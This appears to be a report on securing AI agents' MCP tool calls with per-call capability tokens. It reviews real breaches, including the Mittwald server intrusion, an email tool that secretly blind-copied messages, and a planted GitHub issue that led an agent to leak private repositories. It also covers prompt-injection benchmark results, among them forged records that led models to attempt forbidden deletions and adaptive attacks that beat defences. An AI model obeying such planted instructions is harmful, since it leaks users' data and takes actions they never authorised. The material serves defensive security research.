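| | Thief with one stolen token | Intruder inside the tool server | Hostile tool whose output misleads the agent | Intruder at the issuer |
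|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Stop nothing, because the issuer checked the genuine tool before creating the token | May detect replaced code, but not an intruder who takes over the genuine program | Keep out unknown or altered tools, but don't test what an approved tool writes | Stop nothing, because the intruder can skip them |
| Authority limits | Restrict the thief to the action in the token | Restrict the intruder to actions that people approved | Stop calls outside the approval, however convincing the text | Stop only what the provider limits for itself |
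| Expiry | Ends the thief's access within minutes | Does little, because new tokens keep arriving | Does little, because the agent makes the harmful call while its token is valid | Stops nothing, because the intruder can create new tokens |
| Use counts | Allow one use at most, and none if the tool acts first | Allow one effect per approval | Stop repeated calls, but not the first harmful one | Do little, because the intruder can invent approvals |
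| Proof of possession | Makes a copied token useless without the key | Stops nothing on the server, where the intruder can use the tool's key | Stops nothing, because genuine tools sign the calls | Stops nothing, because the intruder can tie tokens to their own key |
| What remains | One permitted action, if the token is a bearer token | Every permitted action, all the data the tool receives, and false reports to the agent | Any harm that fits within the user's permission | Any action the provider accepts from that issuer |

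The design works best against the thief. If the provider requires proof of possession, the thief can't use a copied token. Otherwise, the limit on uses matters more than the expiry time. Suppose a bearer token allows a payment of 180 euros to any payee, and a thief copies it as soon as the issuer creates it. At one request a second, the thief could take 54,000 euros in five minutes. A limit of one use reduces this to 180 euros, or to nothing if Invoice Pay uses the token first. A client secret is more useful to the thief than a token, because it can be used to request new tokens. The Python kit flaw that The Hacker News reported in September 2026 exposed client secrets.

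A hostile tool can mislead an agent, and so can hostile text that a genuine tool fetches. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, includes an example of the second in its timeline of MCP breaches. Researchers at Invariant Labs planted instructions in a GitHub issue, a public bug report or request. An agent read the issue, then copied the contents of private repositories, including salary information, into a public pull request. It used genuine tools and a valid access token that covered far more than the task required.

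AuthZed attributes the leak to the combination of a broad token and untrusted text. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented access to the private ones. But some tasks require an agent to read private code and write to a public page, and then each call is within its permissions. Limits on individual calls can't prevent a leak in that case unless they also restrict what the agent may write.

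The closest public case to an intruder at the issuer is a flaw at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for other developers. Researchers at GitGuardian found in June 2025 that the flaw exposed a single long-lived token with access to about 3,000 hosted servers. French reported in SC Media that Smithery replaced the token and fixed the flaw within two days, and that there was no sign that attackers had used it. The comparison isn't exact, because the token controlled servers and didn't create credentials. Still, one secret at a shared service put thousands of tools at risk, and better security at any single tool wouldn't have helped.

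### The Mittwald breach

Attackers have already broken into tool servers. Mittwald CM Service, a German hosting company that mostly serves web agencies, ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported for The Record that attackers had exploited a flaw in this server, compromised 56 customer projects and gone undetected for eight days.

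Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published a timeline on 7 November 2026. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, summarizes it in English:

- **21 October:** The attacker first tested the flaw.
- **From 23 October:** The attacker opened test accounts, behaved much like an ordinary customer and tried simple injection attacks.
- **27 October:** The attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later.
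- **4 November:** Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour, traced it to the MCP server and shut the server down.
- **5 November:** Mittwald blocked the affected projects. It also closed logins to its control panel, mStudio, and remote command-line access through SSH.
- **6 November:** Investigators had examined the 56 projects, and repeated scans found no others.
- **7 November:** Mittwald reopened mStudio and SSH.

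The attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server, but didn't get any passwords. A service issues a session token after a login so that the customer doesn't have to log in again for every request. Each stolen token gave the attacker that customer's full rights in mStudio, including access to all their projects. Many customers are agencies, so one token could probably give access to the websites of several businesses.

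Two-factor authentication didn't protect these customers, because the service had already checked the second factor when it issued the token. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt* makes this point and reports signs that someone retrieved files, databases or mailboxes from some of the projects. Cyberdine is another hosting company, so it has an interest in the story, but it attributes its account to Mittwald. Mittwald said it had found no evidence that customer data had been published.

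A second attack followed on the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in the company's website. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, the company closed mStudio and SSH again as a precaution but found no evidence of access to its internal systems. On 13 November the MCP server was still offline, and Mittwald hadn't yet said what the original flaw was. Martin reports that it was unclear whether that flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library.

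Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps in the logs. This is weak evidence, since an ordinary script is just as fast. Either way, an attacker who needs only seconds per step can do a lot with a token that lasts five minutes.

### Would shorter or narrower tokens have helped Mittwald?

Mittwald hasn't published enough detail to settle this, so what follows is analysis, not a finding of its investigation.

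As documented, Mittwald's design already had several of the recommended properties. Mittwald's *MCP Integration* promises customers temporary tokens with specific permissions, which they can revoke at any time. According to the setup guide, an access token lasts about an hour and is read-only by default. Customers could also use long-lived API tokens, which the guide describes as a security risk if they leak. It isn't clear how the stolen session tokens relate to these access tokens. The stolen tokens gave the customer's full rights, so perhaps the server used a broad internal credential to carry out requests that arrived with a narrow one. If so, the narrow token would have protected customers against a misbehaving assistant but not against an intruder in the server.

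A one-hour lifetime would have protected customers who had used the server only before 27 October, because their tokens would have expired before the attacker got in. It would have done little for customers who kept using the server. Mittwald's *OAuth Consent and Refresh Behavior* describes how an assistant's software renews its access token without asking the user. If the attacker could read tokens throughout the eight days, a constantly active assistant would have exposed up to 192 of them. With a five-minute lifetime, the attacker would have obtained up to 2,304 tokens but had about the same access.

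The customer's full rights also included creating new credentials. Anthropic's *mittwald*, the connector's listing in Claude's directory, says the connector can manage SSH users, SSH keys and API tokens. An intruder with the same rights could create an SSH user in a few seconds and keep using it after the stolen token had expired. Mittwald seems to have taken this risk seriously, because besides revoking the session tokens and blocking API keys, it told customers to look for SSH users they hadn't created. It also advised affected customers to replace the passwords that projects often contain for databases, mail accounts and outside services.

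A short expiry time gives little protection if a token's holder can use it to create a credential that lasts longer. This suggests that the right to create credentials should be separate from every other right, and that few tools should have it.

The connector's other safety features were mostly designed to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. According to Anthropic's listing, the connector never opened a command line or transferred files itself. It returned a command or link for the customer to run or open on their own machine. Mittwald also says that destructive operations require confirmation. But a thief with an mStudio token can run the command directly, and probably never sees the confirmation prompt.

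Narrower tokens would have reduced the harm more reliably. If an agency's assistant was updating one website, a token for that project alone would have kept the agency's other clients out of reach, and a read-only token couldn't have created an SSH user. Cornelißen gives similar advice to people who use third-party connectors. The benefit shrinks with time, because an intruder who stays for eight days collects a token for each project the assistant works on during that period. The intruder still can't reach anything the assistant had a right to access but didn't need in that time.

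Proof of possession would have made tokens useless if copied to another machine, provided the server's key never left protected hardware. The intruder would have had to keep working through the server, so shutting it down on 4 November would have ended that access at once. The attack itself would still have worked, because an intruder who controls the server can have it sign requests.

### Eight days inside Invoice Pay

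The same reasoning gives a limit on losses in the payment example. Suppose an intruder takes over Invoice Pay and also remains unnoticed for eight days. The tool makes 12 payments of 180 euros an hour, around the clock, and gets a new single-use token for each. The number of tokens that pass through it is:

12 × 24 × 8 = 2,304

If the intruder can choose the payee, the most they can take is:

2,304 × 180 = 414,720 euros

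The token's lifetime doesn't affect this calculation, because the intruder is inside the program that receives each token and can use it immediately, whether it lasts five minutes or ten seconds. Changing what the token allows makes a large difference, as the table shows.

| What the company gives Invoice Pay | Most the intruder can divert in eight days |
|---|---|
| A standing key for the whole account | Everything in the account, including money that arrives later |
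| Single-use tokens for up to 500 euros, any payee | 1,152,000 euros |
| Single-use tokens for exactly 180 euros, any payee | 414,720 euros |
| Single-use tokens for exactly 180 euros, fixed payee | Nothing |

The figures in the middle rows are upper limits. A company that pays invoices only during an eight-hour working day would use 768 tokens in eight days, worth 138,240 euros at 180 euros each. Suppliers would also complain about missing payments, perhaps before the eight days were over.

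The last row holds only if the account number comes from the company's supplier file, the provider pays the same account that it checked, and the intruder isn't one of the suppliers. The provider also has to keep its own count of uses. Otherwise the intruder could pay Example Supplies many times. That wouldn't enrich the intruder, but the company would have to recover the money.

A daily spending limit would not stop an intruder who replaces the payee on ordinary payments without adding new ones. Normal payments total 51,840 euros a day, so the company has to set the limit above that, and the redirected payments would never reach it. The limit works much better against a stolen standing key, because the thief would otherwise try to empty the account quickly.

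The intruder can still do harm when the payee is fixed. They can read every supplier's name, account number and invoice amount, and could use these details to send convincing fake invoices. They can also refuse to pay invoices or misreport payments. If Invoice Pay reports that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't, the supplier waits and nobody at the company knows why. Reporting that a successful payment has failed is more expensive, because the employee may approve the invoice again, and the issuer has no obvious reason to refuse a second token for a genuine new approval.

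The company shouldn't rely on the tool's reports for this. A separate program, with its own read-only access to the provider, could compare the provider's list of payments with the approvals and the issuance log. This would reveal both false reports. The provider could also refuse a second payment for the same invoice number. False reports are harder to detect for tools that don't move money, because there is often no independent record. For example, if a search tool leaves out a document, the assistant has nothing to compare the results with.

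### The email tool that kept a copy

A compromised tool can cause harm without doing anything the user would recognize as forbidden. Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, and it worked. Version 1.0.16 then secretly blind-copied every message to the developer's own address.

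The tool needed the text of each email to do its job, so nobody had to steal anything to get it. BeyondMachines, a security news publisher, lists the material at risk, including legal documents, patient data, banking records, and API keys and access tokens that people had sent by email. A copied email could therefore also give the developer access to other systems. The copies went to an address at `giftshop.club`, apparently one of the developer's ordinary side projects.

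Koi Security, which found the change, referred to 1,500 compromised installations a week. That number probably counts downloads, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so it doesn't show how many companies lost email. The developer deleted the package from npm when Koi contacted him. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* points out that organizations already using it remained affected, because the deletion didn't remove installed copies.

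Most of the defences in the first table would have made little difference here. A signature check would have passed because the tool came from its real publisher. Even a ten-second token would not have helped, because the tool made the copy while sending the email. A single-use token would still have let the tool send one email and copy it. Permission to "send email" would also have covered sending the copy.

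A very precise token could have blocked this method. Suppose Postmark accepted capability tokens, and the token for one email fixed its recipients. Under the rule that refuses any argument the token doesn't name, Postmark would reject the tool's request because of its extra `bcc` argument. This would be an improvement, but the developer could get around it by having the tool send the text straight to his own server, since that transmission would involve no token for Postmark to check.

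Stopping the second method requires an outbound network limit, which lets the machine or container running the tool connect only to listed addresses. An email tool for Postmark may need to reach only Postmark. But the limit wouldn't have stopped the original method, because the tool connected only to Postmark, and Postmark delivered the blind copy. Monitoring the company's own network might not have revealed much either, however suspicious the gift shop's address looked.

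A company can also send a tool less data. Invoice Pay needs a payee, an amount, a currency and an invoice number. It doesn't need the invoice itself, the supplier's email or the rest of the employee's conversation, and under MCP the host can withhold all of these. This is harder with an email tool, which can't send a message it doesn't have. The company can still keep some messages out of a third party's tool and avoid emailing API keys.

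Koi recommends confirming that each MCP server comes from an official source, reading its code and checking the changes in every update, ITPro reports. This would probably have worked in this case, since an unfamiliar email address is easy to spot in a short list of changes. It is doubtful that companies would keep this up for every tool, and a developer who expected a review could hide the change better. An easier precaution is to install exact versions and delay updates for a week or two, unless they fix a security flaw, so that someone else may find the problem first.

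### Malware that runs before any tool call

Postmark-mcp acted only when the assistant sent an email, but software installed on a person's own computer can act as soon as it starts. The host starts a local tool server as an ordinary program, usually under the employee's account. The program can then read any file the account can read, even before the host asks for a list of functions.

UpGuard, a security vendor, describes an example from February 2026 in which a criminal operation called SmartLoader copied an MCP server for the Oura Ring, a health-tracking device, and added malware. SmartLoader had spent three months making the fake look credible. It created five GitHub accounts with AI-generated personas and had them copy one another's projects to look like an active group of developers. It then got the fake server listed in a legitimate registry.

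The server did everything the real one did, so a user had no reason to suspect it. Meanwhile, the malware collected browser passwords, cloud session tokens, SSH keys and files from cryptocurrency wallets.

A capability token for the Oura service would have been irrelevant to this attack. The malware used the ambient authority of the employee's account, so it needed no permission from the assistant or any issuer. All the checks on Invoice Pay happen when a call reaches the payment provider, and the malware never made such a call.

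An identity check before installation could have helped, but only if it relied on more than the fake's plausible history and its place in a genuine registry, since an attacker can arrange both. In Metere's design, the host accepts only publishers whose keys the company has chosen in advance, so it refuses an unknown publisher however active the project looks. The employee might then ask an administrator to add the key, and the administrator would need a better source than the registry to find out who the publisher is.

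Short-lived tokens reduce the value of what such malware steals. If the employee's machine holds only tokens that expire in five minutes and need a key in protected hardware, they are of little use to a thief elsewhere. A GitHub access token in a configuration file, or a payment key like the company's old one, keeps working until someone notices the theft. But while the malware is still running, it may be able to use the protected key, so the company has to remove the malware before issuing new credentials.

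The main defence is isolation: running the tool where there is little to steal. A container or virtual machine can give the tool its own small set of files, without browser profiles, SSH keys or other tools' configuration files. Limiting outbound network access makes it harder for the tool to send out anything it does find. A separate user account on the same machine provides weaker isolation, but is much better than nothing.

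Isolation takes effort to set up and makes tools less convenient to use. A tool that edits documents needs access to them, and someone has to decide which ones it can open. If the setup is tedious, employees will probably give each tool access to their whole home directory, and the container then protects very little. Isolation is easiest for tools with a narrow job, such as a payment tool that reads no local files and connects to one provider.

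The company also has to isolate the credentials themselves. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026) reports on an attack that Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, disclosed in November 2026. An MCP server in Chainstack's development environment didn't authenticate callers and had administrator rights over a cluster of machines. The attacker later used compromised machine identities to reach parts of the production system and a VPN key to connect to the database network. The attacker then queried a production database containing customers' names and email addresses.

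The machine identities seem to have worked equally well for anyone who controlled the machines. If they had been valid only in a separate trust domain for development, the attacker would have needed another way into production. A test copy of Invoice Pay needs the same separation, and its server shouldn't hold any key that can connect to the production version.

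## Does checking every call stop attacks in experiments, and at what cost?

Most experiments on per-call checks test them only against prompt injection. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's *AGENTCAP* (November 2026) comes closest to testing the whole design. In their system, every tool call needs its own short-lived capability token. They assume an attacker can write anything into the documents, messages and tool results that an agent reads, but can't forge signatures or get around the checks. Their results therefore don't cover an intruder inside a tool server or at the issuer.

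### How AGENTCAP decides on a call

In AGENTCAP, the model only proposes calls and labels each with a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the MCP tools passes the proposal to a policy engine, which acts as the issuer and decides whether to create a token. A separate gateway, the enforcement point, checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

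1. The system hasn't shut the agent off for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested tool is in the policy's catalog.
3. No sensitive argument comes only from untrusted text.
4. The policy allows this tool for the stated purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any required earlier steps, such as reading the balance before a transfer.
7. The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

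The stated purpose gives little protection by itself, because a misled model can supply an acceptable one. The check on where arguments came from is harder to bypass. The policy writer marks the user's request and certain data fields as trusted, and free text, such as the body of an email, as untrusted. The system then records which values appeared in which source.

Suppose an invoice contains a new account number that appears nowhere else. AGENTCAP would refuse to pay the invoice. If the number were also in the company's supplier file, and the policy marked that file as trusted, the payment could go ahead. The check would therefore block payment to a fraudulent account that isn't in the file, but it would also block payment to an honest new supplier whom nobody has added yet.

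In AGENTCAP's sample policy for a bank, a transfer token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, but not the recipient or the amount. The policy engine checks the recipient before issuing the token, but the policy doesn't protect the amount. The token is therefore less precise than one that allows only a payment of 180 euros to Example Supplies, and more of the protection depends on the issuer.

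### Results on two benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two public collections of attacks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases in which an attacker tries to cause direct harm or steal data. The researchers added 51 cases without attacks, which they built from InjecAgent's 17 user tasks.

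| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AGENTCAP | Drop in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% | 2.0 points |

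These are large reductions for a modest loss of useful work. The net clean losses were three and seven tasks out of 97 on AgentDojo, and two and one out of 51 on InjecAgent. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for some of the difference.

Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some aimed only to make the agent write certain text, so there was no harmful tool call to check. In others, the attacker chose an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the policy did protect the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled. The last two kinds result from mistakes in the policy, which a better token format wouldn't fix.

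Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the policies before the runs, so those mistakes presumably left the same gaps open when GPT-5.4 took the tests, but it didn't make the calls that would have gone through them. The zeros for GPT-5.4 therefore reflect both the model and the gate, and another model might do worse behind the same gate.

The policy writers worked from the tool specifications and the descriptions of the benchmark's user tasks. They didn't adjust the policies to the attacks or the results, but they knew what the users would ask for, an advantage that a company wouldn't have.

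### Hand-written and generated policies

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy instead, drafting rules from the user's request and revising them as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares each revision with the current rules. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but one that adds permissions needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

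In Shi and colleagues' own test with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every added permission was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and each addition, no attacks succeeded.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent with GPT-4o on the 949 attacked cases they had used for AGENTCAP. The two systems allowed about the same share of attacks, but Progent completed only 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AGENTCAP. Progent's generated rules often limited an argument to values the model had predicted from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values.

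This comparison tests how the rules were written at least as much as it tests the two designs. AGENTCAP used rules that people wrote in advance for known tasks, whereas Progent had to produce its rules during the work. Progent also accepts hand-written rules, but the rerun doesn't show how it would have performed with AGENTCAP's.

### How much of this does the token do?

One small scenario shows the effect of the token separately from that of the policy. The agent had a legitimate job to finish, and an attacker induced three malicious calls. With standing authority, all three went through. AGENTCAP blocked all three and let the agent finish the job. A version that limited only the lifetime and the number of calls allowed eight calls before its budget ran out.

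The stripped-down version couldn't tell a malicious call from a legitimate one, so the blocking must have come from the conditions for issuing a token, with the token carrying the decision to the gateway. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't run it on AgentDojo or InjecAgent, and they didn't run AGENTCAP there without its check on the source of arguments. Their results therefore don't show how much of the fall from 45.63% to 5.09% each part caused.

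*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a similar system and better separates the effects of its parts. The system turns the user's request into permissions that specify the tool, the allowed source of each sensitive argument, the stage of the task and the number of uses. Li, Cao and Xiao removed one part at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B and a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Attacks succeeded in 45.4% of cases with no defence, 5.1% with the full system and 24.0% with only the check on argument values removed. In this test, that check accounted for a little under half of the total reduction.

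In another test, Li and colleagues collected 285 unauthorized proposals and added the checks one at a time. Checking the tool's name blocked 31 proposals, and checking the source of the arguments blocked another 23. Checking the stage of the task then blocked 113 more, as did checking the use count. These proportions depend on the mix of proposals, and Li and colleagues had deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls, so the results don't show that use counts matter more than the source of arguments.

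The remaining five proposals all came from one task. In that task, the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number came from a trusted source.

The quality of the argument check matters too. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, wrote four increasingly strict checks and tried 33 working attack variants on each. The variants used tricks such as adding a second recipient to a list or hiding an address inside a longer one. A plain list of allowed tools would have admitted 27 variants, simple argument checks 18, more careful checks 6, and task-specific permissions only 1. In their simulations, the simple and careful checks did equally well until the attacker varied the arguments, so a test with fixed attacks could make a poor check look good.

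### A token in the prompt is only advice

The same token can be nearly useless if the check is in the wrong place. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, August 2026, substantially corrected in October) distinguishes two arrangements for a tool that deletes files.

In the first, software puts a signed, expiring token in the model's system prompt and tells the model that risky calls require one. The model is supposed to avoid those calls if it has no valid token. In the second, the program that runs the tool checks for a valid token before it deletes anything, whatever the model has decided.

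Leong planted a forged record in the context of four models and counted how often they attempted a forbidden deletion. GPT-4.1-mini attempted it in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The outside check rejected all of these attempts and still allowed 97.5% to 98.2% of authorized deletions for the three models that had attempted forbidden ones.

The program is built to refuse any call without a token, so, as Leong makes clear, the absence of forbidden deletions is not a finding about the models. For the same reason, only the second arrangement is enforcement. A model may overlook an instruction about tokens or act on a forged record that overrides it, but nothing the model writes can make the program accept a call that lacks the signature.

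Leong later tested the outside check on a real directory of files, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models never saw the tokens. Planted text led them to attempt 83 deletions outside the folder that the token covered, and the check denied all 83. In 34 of these attempts, the path went through a symbolic link, an entry that sits in one folder but points to another. A check that read only the text of the path would have allowed those 34.

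When the planted text named a target inside the permitted folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The check allowed these deletions because the token was valid and the folder was permitted.

Defences inside the prompt can still reduce the number of bad calls that reach the check. Aljumaily and colleagues tested two small open models. Qwen2.5-1.5B proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 84%. The strictest outside check admitted 1.3% and 7.7%, respectively. Marking untrusted text in the prompt and adding a detector model left attack success at 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger, so this worked better than the outside check for the larger model, but all the attacks in that comparison were fixed in advance.

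### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can try again with different wording, but neither AGENTCAP nor ToolFence has been tested against an attacker who adapts to the defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the planted text repeatedly, using only how often each version had worked as feedback. PIGuard, a classifier used as a defence, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

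Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero, but the rewritten attacks weakened all of them except Progent. This is encouraging for AGENTCAP, which also checks arguments outside the model, though it doesn't replace testing AGENTCAP itself. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user asked the agent to follow instructions in the content, for example to do whatever an email said.

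Longer attacks are hard to stop even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. ToolFence stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but on AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads the attacker's instructions over several records, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3% with no defence. The harmful step had come to look like a necessary part of the task, and the model that reviews requests for extra permissions sometimes approved more than it should have.

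The older benchmarks may also be too easy. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), frontier models have saturated static benchmarks such as AgentDojo since fall 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 33.23% of attacks that succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.4, though Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran the model with its reasoning turned off, which may explain the discrepancy. Newer models have since superseded GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the benefit of the same gate could be quite different today.

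### The cost in time

Computation is the smallest overhead. In AGENTCAP, issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and checking it took 79.9. Together they took about 0.15 milliseconds, or 0.3% of a fast MCP call of 50 milliseconds. Verifying a chain of three delegations took 151.4 microseconds.

These figures exclude network time. If the issuer runs on another machine, a one-millisecond round trip takes almost seven times as long as issuing and checking combined. Systems that consult a language model are slower still. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, an AgentDojo task took 6.31 seconds on average with no defense and 10.3 seconds with ToolFence. CaMeL, a stricter design that has the model write a program and runs it in a restricted interpreter, took 81.7 seconds.

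### The cost of writing policies

AGENTCAP avoids those delays because its gate never calls a model, but people have to do more work beforehand. For each tool, someone has to list the permitted purposes, the required earlier steps, the sensitive arguments and the output fields to trust. Someone also has to decide which permissions an agent mustn't hold together. Eight permissions make 28 pairs, eleven make 55, and a company with 50 permissions would have 1,225.

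Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks such policies for mistakes, and it found one in their own customer-service example. The policy required an agent to hold a certain permission before deleting a customer, but another rule didn't allow that permission and deletion together, so nobody could delete a customer. They also had to correct a similar pattern in the banking policy. If the designers of the language made this mistake with only eight permissions, administrators will probably make it too.

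Models can write the rules faster, but with more dangerous errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* reports that when one model wrote access policies in a single step, 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something were wrong. Of those that should have restricted access to an item's owner, 60% lacked that condition.

*AutoCedar* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. A person first approves a plan of what the policy should do, then a model proposes rules and a verifier tests them against the plan. The resulting policy matched the correct one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Among completed runs, every remaining error came from the plan, so human review is still needed but can focus there.

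### Refused work

An honest agent can also have trouble recovering from a refusal. AGENTCAP starts each agent with a trust score of 0.8 and multiplies it by 0.7 after any refusal or other suspicious event, so an immediate refusal lowers the score to 0.56. Each normal result raises the score by 1% of the gap between it and 1.

The sample bank policy requires at least 0.8 for a transfer. With the default settings, the agent would therefore need 79 normal results before it could make another payment:

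1 − 0.44 × 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 0.80

A single mistaken refusal could stop an expense assistant from paying anyone for the rest of the day. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of the trust system, and the legitimate request in each trial went through. But those trials don't show how often an honest mistake would have this effect in a long working session.

ToolFence handles missing permissions more flexibly, by letting a separate model that hasn't read the untrusted text approve a narrow addition when a call isn't covered. When Li and colleagues turned off this review on one benchmark, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 5.1% to 4.8%.

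### Services that accept only a standing key

Even if a company writes a good policy, the service behind a tool may accept only a long-lived key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives this as a reason why many MCP tools ask users for long-lived API keys. AGENTCAP doesn't require the service to change, because its gateway passes approved calls to an ordinary MCP server. But that server may still hold the long-lived key, which could then be stolen.

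Surveys of MCP servers suggest that most deployments are far from checking every call. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% used static tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a smaller scan, found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth. The two samples differ too much to show a trend. Neither survey has a category for capability tokens that cover a single call, so there is still no figure for how many companies use them.

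OAuth doesn't guarantee a sound login either. Zhou and colleagues tested the 119 OAuth servers that let clients register automatically and that they could test from start to finish, and found at least one flaw in every one. The rate may not hold for the rest.

Many of the open servers probably matter little, since most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its operators had connected to the internet without a login. Anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.
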